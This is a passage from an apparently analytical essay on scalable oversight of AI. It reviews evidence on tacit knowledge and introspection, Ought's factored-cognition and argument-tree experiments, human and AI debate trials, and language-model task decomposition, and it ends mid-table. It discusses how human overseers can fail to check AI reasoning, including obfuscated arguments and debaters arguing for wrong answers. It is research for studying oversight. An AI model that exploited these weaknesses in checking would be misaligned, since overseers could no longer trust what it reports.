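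So nested messages are a reasonable way to state a meaning that somebody has already found, but finding it is harder. Dai asked how the method would handle a 20-word sentence he had picked for its subtle ambiguity, about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". In Christiano's sketch, a worker tries every way of cutting the sentence in two, asks for the plausible meanings of each part, and then asks how plausible each combination is. Christiano wasn't sure this would ever find the second meaning Dai had in mind without a very large database search.

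The number of questions depends on whether workers can reuse answers. If workers split each part in the same way and nobody reuses anything, a 20-word sentence leads to about 1.2 billion questions about what some phrase means. But the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so workers with a shared notebook of answers would need far fewer questions. Each run may still have many possible meanings.

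Dai also asked how the group would learn from mistakes. When a customer sends back a bad translation made by ordinary software, a programmer can look for the first intermediate result that sounds wrong to her. Workers who see only fragments can no longer use their sense of the language in this way. Another participant proposed starting from the corrected translation and asking, at each step, which change to a helper's answer would have produced it. This could work if the group was missing a fact, such as the meaning of an idiom. It is less promising if the group lacks a concept, such as Dai's example of implicature, which is what speakers suggest without stating it, as when "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed. A group without this concept might have to invent part of linguistics to correct one sentence.

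Christiano replied that the group should use whatever mechanism an ordinary learning system uses, and that this will sometimes be a heuristic that works well but has no detectable structure. That may keep the group competitive, but it means giving up on stating this part of the skill in words. In machine translation, engineers spent decades writing explicit rules of grammar and vocabulary, and programs that learned from examples later outperformed those rules. This is some evidence that a version of the skill written in words is inefficient, although no team of engineers ever had as many working hours as a large tree of workers would.

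### Lasers that didn't work

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't state. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how it spreads among scientists by following laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He reported that no scientist succeeded using only written sources. Everyone who built a working copy had talked to people in person, and talking to a middleman who had never built one didn't help.

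The failure of middlemen is the more worrying result for amplification, because most answers in a tree of workers pass through people who have only read about the subject. But Collins also knew what the written instructions had left out. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he explained that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (resistance to changes in current) for the laser to work. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, while someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it close to the electrode.

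The case shows a failure of access, because the successful builders didn't know which of the things they did were essential. They could have reported the length and position of every part, but the important wire length would have been one entry among thousands. The instruction "Keep this wire short" is easy to say, and anybody with a ruler can check it, so the case is no evidence against expressibility or checkability.

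Unlike the reader of a journal, a worker in an amplification tree can ask follow-up questions. But to ask how far the capacitor is from the electrode, he would have to suspect that the distance mattered, and the people copying the laser did not suspect this.

Collins later studied measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how long a piece keeps vibrating. Russian scientists made these measurements about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated them. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge, and suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would help others reproduce such findings.

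### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

People also sincerely give false reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In the paper's best-known study, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings arranged in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. According to a summary from MIT OpenCourseWare, people gave various reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

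Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people who seem to be reporting a mental process are usually guessing at a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their quality, so she says she chose hers for its quality. Like the manager's memo about his friend's son, her answer is short and clear but won't help anyone predict what she will choose after somebody rearranges the table. This is strong evidence that asking people is not a reliable way to learn what caused their choices. But "she tends to pick the one on the right" describes the cause perfectly well, so the finding is not evidence about whether such causes can be put into words.

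Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion has had critics from the start. Some objected that the two never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. These critics also found inappropriate statistical tests in several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates, and reanalysed one study to show that its subjects did have access to their reasons. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, which seems a better question for oversight too.

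*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy, because the usual interpretations misidentify what introspection is about. For example, a shopper who reports that a pair felt softer may be right about the feeling, even if the position of the stockings caused it. Introspection could then still be a source of knowledge about experience, but an overseer usually wants to know what would have changed the decision.

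Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme had continued its work. To do so, their group had developed a method in which they showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Most people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing it. An overseer who heard only those reasons would have little reason to doubt them.

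### Reasoning without language

People may report their reasoning poorly because it didn't take place in words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) collects the evidence that language and thought are separate in the brain. The language network, a set of areas in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen, read, speak or write. It hardly responds when they do arithmetic, judge a logical argument, read computer code or work out what someone else believes.

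Some people can also reason with little or no language. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other brain injury, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and find their way around. Some deaf children spend years with little or no language because their parents can't sign. This harms them in many ways, but they can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes. Other people can have nearly normal language but seriously impaired reasoning.

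Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested logic because many philosophers have thought it depends on language. In one task, people saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In healthy volunteers, finding a rule produced slightly more activity in the language network than applying a known one, but the network responded over four times more strongly to language. In another task, volunteers judged arguments written in sentences. Harder deductions produced no more activity in the language network than easy ones of similar length.

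The researchers also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., whose aphasia was so severe that they could hardly tell who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, scores not significantly different from those of healthy people. On a test of completing visual patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which was 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

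Only two patients took part, because aphasia this severe is rare. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* used magnetic stimulation to temporarily inhibit part of a language area in healthy volunteers. This impaired their reasoning about sentences but not their deduction. Inhibiting an area associated with logic produced the opposite pattern, though the drop in deduction was not statistically significant.

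Other studies of aphasia seem to contradict these results. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports a card-sorting test in which patients had to discover the sorting rule. 70% of the patients completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severe language impairment completed more than one. Kean and colleagues reply to findings of this kind that strokes often damage neighbouring areas as well, so language and reasoning can fail together even if neither depends on the other. This is a good reply because a single person who reasons well without language shows that language isn't necessary for reasoning. The results also conflict less than they seem to, since many patients in the card-sorting study who had mainly lost grammar did well, and its conclusion is that grammar and reasoning are independent. Poor reasoning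 was associated with impaired comprehension and the loss of word meanings.

Some researchers reject the idea of a separate language network. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that language is widely distributed across the brain, and that studies miss this because they average and subtract so much of the data. Fedorenko and others published a reply in 2025. The separation is also less clean on some tasks. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responds when people interpret pictures of events, though they can do this without it. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull uses linguistic theory to answer Fedorenko and colleagues, arguing that language creates thoughts, mainly for talking to oneself.

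Reasoning done without words may still be possible to put into words. G.S. drew diagrams of the rules he had found, including one that healthy people would call "reverse the numbers". The evidence bears on whether listeners have access to the original reasoning. If people reason in some other form and then translate the result into language, listeners hear only the translation and can't compare it with the original.

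Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that most words have several meanings, which matters for checkability. This ambiguity makes communication efficient because speakers can leave out whatever listeners already know from the context. An artificial language designed to remove ambiguity was too complicated for people to learn. Ordinary language therefore works best between people who share a situation, but the workers in amplification share very little context.

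Rothschild (2024) makes the best case on the other side in *Language and Thought*, arguing that language helps us think because it leaves so much out. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A reasoner who had to consider every detail in the video would be overwhelmed, but a sentence keeps the few facts we care about. His evidence comes from AI, where he found that only systems trained extensively on language could reason well across many subjects, though he leaves open how far this applies to people. If he is right, words are a very efficient medium for general reasoning, and putting knowledge into words is often worth the loss of detail. That loss is still a problem for translators and laser builders, whose skills depend on the detail.

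### Missing words

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language with no word for any exact quantity, even one, according to *Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008). The researchers showed Pirahã speakers a row of objects and asked them to make a matching row. The speakers did this perfectly, even with large numbers, as long as they could see the original. They made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity, for example after the researchers hid the objects. In later tests in another village, speakers made mistakes even when the objects stayed in view, so it isn't certain how much people can do without number words.

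On the 2008 interpretation, number words are a tool for keeping track of a quantity across time and place, which workers need to do when they pass messages to one another. A worker who could say only "some" or "more" could match a row in front of him but couldn't tell the next worker how long it was. But this gap is easy to fill, since Pirahã speakers could in principle learn number words, and Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the symbol "9" compresses nine objects as well as the word does. The Pirahã results are therefore evidence of a limit in one language's current vocabulary, but only weak evidence about what an extended and learnable language could express.

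Smell gives a similar result. In *Differential Ineffability and the Senses* (2014), Stephen Levinson and Asifa Majid proposed measuring how strongly each sense resists description and comparing the results. Majid and Niclas Burenhult (2014) found that speakers of Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula, named smells as easily as colours, while English speakers found smells much harder to name. The difficulty is therefore partly specific to English, although many writers have assumed that smells are hard to describe in any language. Even a good smell vocabulary has limits, since knowing the general word for a kind of smell may not be enough to tell two similar perfumes apart.

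A language can also express some concepts only at length. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, give the example of things that are red or square but not both. Using only "and", "or" and "not", we have to say "red and not square, or not red and square", which takes five logical words. If the language had a word for "one or the other but not both", we would need only that one.

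The difference grows quickly. Suppose a concept covers everything that has an odd number of ten given features. A list of the qualifying combinations has 512 entries. If we go through the features one at a time and name each intermediate result, 45 uses of "and", "or" and "not" are enough. With the word "odd", the definition fits in a short phrase. All three versions express the same concept, so the evidence bears on how efficiently language describes it and how easily people can check the description, since checking 512 cases is tedious.

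Piantadosi and colleagues taught people more than 100 concepts from examples and compared their guesses with the predictions of models built from different sets of basic logical operations. A rich set predicted the guesses better than a minimal one. The researchers also grant that much human thinking isn't logical in form. A machine with different basic concepts might be able to represent briefly a thought that needs a very long description in English.

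### Turning skill into method

People have had considerable success making skills explicit. Merchants once needed an abacus expert to multiply large numbers, and now children learn to do it on paper in steps anyone can check. Musicians can play a piece they have never heard by reading the score. In both cases, people had to invent a notation first.

The skill of chick sexing can largely be expressed in a page of instructions, although philosophers often use it to illustrate skill that nobody can explain. After years of practice, experts sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour into males and females, with over 98% accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, showed beginners 18 photographs that included some difficult cases, and the beginners got about 60% right. After instructions on where to look and whether to expect a bump or a flat or hollow shape, their accuracy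 rose to 84%, which was comparable to that of experts on the same photographs. The instructions didn't give beginners an expert's speed with live chicks.

Such cases weaken any argument that if a person can't explain how she does something, nobody can. They also suggest that experiments can get around unreliable reports. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by rearranging the clothes, since asking people would have told them nothing. Engineers can find out whether the length of a wire matters by changing it. An overseer who can run tests like these may learn more about a skill than the person or machine that has it could tell her.

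However, these methods depend on knowing whether someone has used the skill successfully. People can see whether a laser works, and a chick eventually grows into a hen or a cockerel. The tasks amplification is meant for, such as setting economic policy, often give no clear result. People would therefore have to put the skill into words without being able to test whether they had left something out.

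## Experiments in which people solve and judge problems piece by piece

The chick-sexing study tested written instructions on photographs for which the researchers already knew the answers. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, also used problems with known answers. It tested whether a group can do difficult thinking when each member sees only a small part of the problem.

Ought hypothesizes that factored cognition works for complex cognitive tasks in general, by splitting each task into easier subtasks that someone can solve without knowing anything about the larger task. For example, a person helping with a hard physics problem might not know that it has anything to do with physics. The strongest version of the hypothesis covers every cognitive task, with subtasks that take about ten minutes each.

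### Ten minutes per person

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a game that volunteers played from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require insight and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player spent ten minutes making notes in a shared document and writing code. A second player, who had seen none of this work, then continued from the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the right answer.

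The 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Their answer to another problem was wrong by only 0.00000001. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, and a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. But 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so these received at most 50 minutes each. Goldhaber and Evans first say that the relay was less efficient than solo work. Later they say only that it "probably" was for inexperienced players, because they made no rigorous comparison.

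The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress but never fixed a line of the program that set the entry for a number's first digit to "false" instead of "true". Anyone who knew where to look could have confirmed the error and corrected it in seconds. But finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. This is a failure of checkability, like an obfuscated argument, except that nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

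One player wrote that some problems came with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and that reading it could take the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. So the game worked roughly as the hypothesis predicts once somebody found a good subtask, but finding one was hard. The players started to improve at this: they labelled their notes to show later players what they could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

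Goldhaber thinks we can conclude little about the larger question from the relay, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulties. The relay also differs from the tree of workers that amplification requires, because each player received everything the previous players had written. Ought later built Mosaic, a prototype web app for splitting questions recursively with pointers, according to Ought's *Factored Cognition* page. Mosaic's users saw only their own subtask.

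### Judging one step of an argument

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a direct test of checkability. Ought asked whether people who each see a single step of an argument can together work out if the conclusion is true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert chose other quotations from the review to rebut each step. The judges never saw the full review. One judge might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see one subclaim and its quotations, and estimate how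 likely that subclaim was. Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 of them with true claims, and collected 2,722 judgments. It compared three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. The full tree, at depth 2, added subclaims and had an average of 4.2 steps.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
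|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** (share of accepted claims that were true) | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| **Recall** (share of true claims accepted) | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| **Accuracy** (share of all verdicts that were right) | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because the method accepted only two claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so the full trees did better than that by 18 percentage points. They still rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought could not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. (The counts behind the first two columns add up to 51 trees, so they seem to include two trees that Ought meant to leave out.)

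The figures are also flattering because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step and often disagreed widely, so Ought had to choose which answer to use, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and how high that answer had to be for the step to pass. For each depth, it picked the settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%. At depth 2, this meant using almost the most sceptical answer and passing a step if that answer was above 23%. With the middle answer and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 55%. Ought says that the method was brittle and that few settings gave good results.

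### Meaning that no short quotation carries

Ought studied the mistakes using a different setting, under which nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. Some mistakes came from careless experts, but many came from how people write.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who read these words literally would reasonably conclude that the activists were teenagers. But Ebert was describing immature people in their twenties. A reader of the whole review could tell this from several remarks, including one that a member of the group had finished college. The second expert could quote only 200 characters at a time, and no passage of that length could correct the impression. Irony caused the same problem in some reviews, where the context that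 revealed it was spread over as many as 5,000 characters.

This difficulty came largely from Ought's rules, which allowed only quotations. Otherwise, the second expert could have written "Ebert says 'kids' as an insult, and one of them is a college graduate", which is short and clear. Ought proposed letting experts rebut in their own words. A judge would then need a way to check that the explanation was right, perhaps by asking another worker to find the line about college.

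Missing evidence caused more of the errors. In one tree, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political* statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Judges tended to accept the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No quotation could reveal this gap, because the evidence was missing from the review itself.

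Amplification is hardest when a passage conveys something that none of its sentences conveys alone. One paragraph of a film review describes how a woman named Ruth meets a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck pouring out smoke, and has the plot of her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No sentence says that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Another review might take two paragraphs to describe scenes that make a film avant-garde, but never use the word. Ought attributed six of the twelve rejections of true claims to evidence that was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small tree.

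These meanings are easy to express. "The reviewer likes the film" is a short sentence, and anyone who reads the paragraph can confirm it in under a minute. But the evidence for it is hard to divide into pieces. The same is true of the translator who can hear that a phrase is wrong only when she reads the whole paragraph.

Ought expects larger trees to help, and says that a tree of depth 5 should settle a wider range of claims. More steps could capture more of the passage, but they would also give judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, independently of one another, they will accept every step of a sound four-step tree 66% of the time, but every step of a sound 30-step tree only 4% of the time. Larger trees would therefore need much more reliable judges or a rule for combining their answers that tolerates some rejections, and for film reviews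 it would be simpler to let each worker read a paragraph.

### Debates about stories

In debate, one person normally reads the whole exchange, so the judging isn't divided in this way. The early trials used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did better when they also had the excerpts, but adding the arguments gave no further gain, and they were most accurate with the excerpts and no arguments.

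One possible reason was that neither writer had responded to the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also gave judges up to five minutes for each decision and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. Judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time when they saw all the arguments and 74.8% when they saw none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

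So people benefited from text that gave them facts, but not from text that reasoned about those facts. This is a poor result for debate, which depends on the reasoning. But the judges could look through the story themselves, so the arguments may have added little. Parrish and colleagues also warn that the single-turn result is not strong evidence against debate in general.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed both the participants and the rules. Most of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debate team, and all of them served as both debaters and judges. Judges couldn't see any of the story except short verified quotations. They read these alongside the debaters' arguments, asked questions, and decided when to stop. For comparison, other sessions used consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single adviser who defends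 the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending a wrong answer.

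Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges chose wrongly in debates. In 46% of these cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Only 4% involved an answer that was merely implied and required large inferences beyond the text. This is encouraging after Ought's results, perhaps partly because the rules, unlike Ought's, let debaters explain quotations in their own words and let a single judge see the whole argument. However, the researchers had selected questions on which careful readers agreed, which probably removed many of the subtler ones.

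It is uncertain how much of the gain came from better reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debates about a hidden passage can beat consultancy by bringing evidence from the passage to the judge. It also warns that consultancy can be artificially weak, because the adviser may have to defend an answer it would never have given. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a debate may end in a stalemate if the best strategy on both sides leads to arguments too complex for the judge to follow.

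### Debates about science and public health

Later trials used questions about the real world instead of hidden stories, and judges may begin with strong opinions on such questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with access to relevant sources. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%).

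When judges began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, about half of them changed their minds. Adding an opponent to argue the other side made this less common among judges with mainstream views. For sceptics, the advantage of debate over a lone adviser was only 4.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

In real use, though, an AI adviser would usually be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, the model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so participants could do well by copying its answers. Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers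 after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment on people working with a language model. The participants probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge that the model lacked. They could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest, without being good at evaluating its arguments. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

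*Human-AI Complementarity* found another case in which bare evidence was more useful than reasoning. Raters had to decide whether sentences written by an AI were accurate, and the study focused on sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Search results and quotations from them helped raters when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. When raters also saw the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The AI alone judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, and sending the uncertain ones to people who saw only the evidence raised this to 91.3%. But as raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

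*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. The researchers asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

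Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. These results are better evidence than the trials with hidden stories, because the debaters had no secret document to quote from. But the debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debaters also knew much more about the topics than the judges, so the gain may again have come mostly from facts the debaters supplied.

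Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Combining their independent votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, judges read the debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The copies in strong HCH can also talk to one another, but in this experiment discussion did not improve accuracy.

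### Why short trials say little about universality

If a team of untrained people solves a task through short texts, then language was good enough for that task, even without special training. A failure could have many causes other than language. Supporters of factored cognition don't expect a small group to solve hard textbook exercises this way without further tricks. They have in mind much larger trees of subtasks, stored solutions to common ones, and software that does some of the splitting. That is a reasonable position, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute with an experiment anyone can afford.

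People can also learn to judge. The two best judges in the trial by Michael and colleagues judged 36 human debates in total and were right in all of them. Most crowdworkers have had no comparable practice, so their results may greatly underestimate what a trained overseer could do. But the fact-checking study suggests that help that works for beginners may fail once they improve.

These experiments could not test some of the four claims. Every answer was a sentence that an ordinary reader could understand, and no task depended on a concept that the judge couldn't have learned in a few minutes. Even perfect scores would not show whether an AI's concepts can be put into words. The debate trials can't test access either, because the researchers told debaters which side to take. A debater who argues for an answer she knows is wrong isn't reporting the reasoning that led to her own view.

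Translation would be a harder test. Teams could translate a difficult text with each worker seeing only a phrase, and bilingual readers could grade the whole translation. The researchers would then add workers, and in other teams let each worker see a sentence or a paragraph. If quality kept improving as the teams grew, even when workers saw only phrases, small pieces of text would seem to be enough for this skill. If quality levelled off and improved again only when workers saw more text, the skill would seem to depend on reading larger passages at once.

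## Experiments in which language models split tasks into text subtasks

A translation test with large teams of people would be expensive, and the same people couldn't repeat it with longer passages because they would remember the text. Language models avoid both problems. Researchers can run thousands of copies of one model, and each copy has access only to the text it receives, doesn't get worse from fatigue, and retains nothing from earlier attempts. They can also give the same model the whole task and compare the results.

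These experiments test whether models can complete a task by passing short texts to each other, but not whether a person could check the work. Copies of a model share all their training, so one copy may understand a message from another that is too brief for a human to understand.

Suppose a model answers questions about a novel less well when each copy reads only one chapter. There are three possible explanations:

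- The task doesn't split. The answers depend on the book in a way that no division into pieces preserves.
- The model splits it badly. It asks every copy for the plot, say, when the question was about the narrator's tone.
- The messages drop information. A copy notices the detail that matters but leaves it out of its reply.

Researchers can test for bad splitting by supplying a better split, and for dropped information by letting the last copy of the model read the original passages. It is much harder to show that a task doesn't split, because there may be a good split that nobody has tried. Any task a network can do can be split into the network's own multiplications, so the claim has to be that no split requiring a practical amount of computation uses only steps a model can do from a short text.

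### From shuffled cards to novels

The 2018 amplification experiments used no natural language, and Christiano and colleagues supplied every split themselves. One task amounts to finding where a card in a deck of 64 ends up after 40 repeats of the same shuffle. Their hand-written algorithm splits this into finding where the card is after 20 shuffles, and then finding where a card starting from that position would be after another 20. This split is exact and loses no information, because the second subtask needs only the position found in the first.

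Novels are harder to divide neatly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. At each stage the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level. People rated each summary against only the text the model had summarised, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting ratings from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

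The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any single stage, because errors accumulated from one stage to the next.

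Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. A larger chunk would probably have fixed this. In a mystery, an early detail may turn out to matter only at the end, after the summary has dropped it. A worker who could go back and ask about the early chapters might recover it.

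A resentment that builds up through dozens of small remarks is harder to capture, because each remark is too minor for a chapter summary even though the resentment may be a main theme of the book. A worker told to list every sign of resentment could find these remarks, but somebody would first have to suspect that the resentment mattered, as with the short wire in the laser.

Wu and colleagues also measured some of the lost information. They had another model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries, and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. It scored 21.0 with the second-to-last level of summaries and 18.5 with the final level, so the last round of compression had removed useful facts.

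The experiment had no comparison with the same task done without splitting, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. We therefore can't tell how much of the shortfall came from splitting and how much from a weak model. Later models can read an entire novel at once, so the comparison is now possible.

### A million moves without an error

Accumulating errors are a serious objection to very large trees of workers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show that such errors can be avoided on at least one task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded reliably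 only up to five or six discs.

In the split version, each copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, makes one move. It receives the rules, the previous move, the position of every disc and a strategy. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disc, the copy moves that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. It then writes down the new position for the next copy.

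At least three copies answer each step, and the system accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system completed the puzzle without error.

The mathematics explains why so few votes are enough. Suppose each copy is right with probability *p*, all wrong copies give the same wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes. The probability that the right answer wins is

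1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 99.9%, a lead of one vote gives almost no chance of completing a million moves correctly. A lead of two gives about 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

The same rule could help with Ought's argument trees. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, requiring a three-vote lead raises the chance that a sound 30-step tree passes from 4% to 96%. But the formula assumes that judges make independent mistakes and that most of them are right. When a short quotation misleads most judges, as the words "rich kids" could, more votes make the verdict less accurate. If 60% of judges misread it, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 40% to 23%.

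Even in the Hanoi puzzle, the mistakes weren't fully independent. One step needed 18 votes because some copies read a peg's list from the wrong end and mistook its largest disc for the top one.

The experiment couldn't reveal bad splitting or dropped information, because the researchers supplied the split and every message gave the full position. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (finding one). Their workers perform such simple steps that a short program could replace them. The result is good evidence that a long chain of short messages can be reliable, but it doesn't show which tasks can be split this way.

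In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the copies choose the split. Some copies proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. Accuracy rose with the number of votes while the maximum depth of splitting stayed the same, so at least part of the success came from voting. Long multiplication is also a procedure that schools teach in words. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or whether finding the split would take too much computation for some of them.

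### Models that choose their own split

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gave models much more freedom. A programming environment stores a long text and gives the model only its length, its first few words and instructions for looking up parts of it. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends pieces to other copies of the model with a question, and stores their replies. The model can pass along a text it has never read, as with the pointers in meta-execution.

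The fairest comparisons use texts short enough for the model to read in full. In OOLONG, a test with 131,000 tokens, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list by meaning and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, with 32,000 tokens, it has to find the pairs of entries that meet some condition. GPT-5 was the main model, with copies of the smaller GPT-5-mini as helpers.

| Method | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
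|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 reads the whole text** | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| **Code, no helpers** | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| **Code and helpers** | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| **Code and up to three levels of helpers** | 58.0 | 76.0 |

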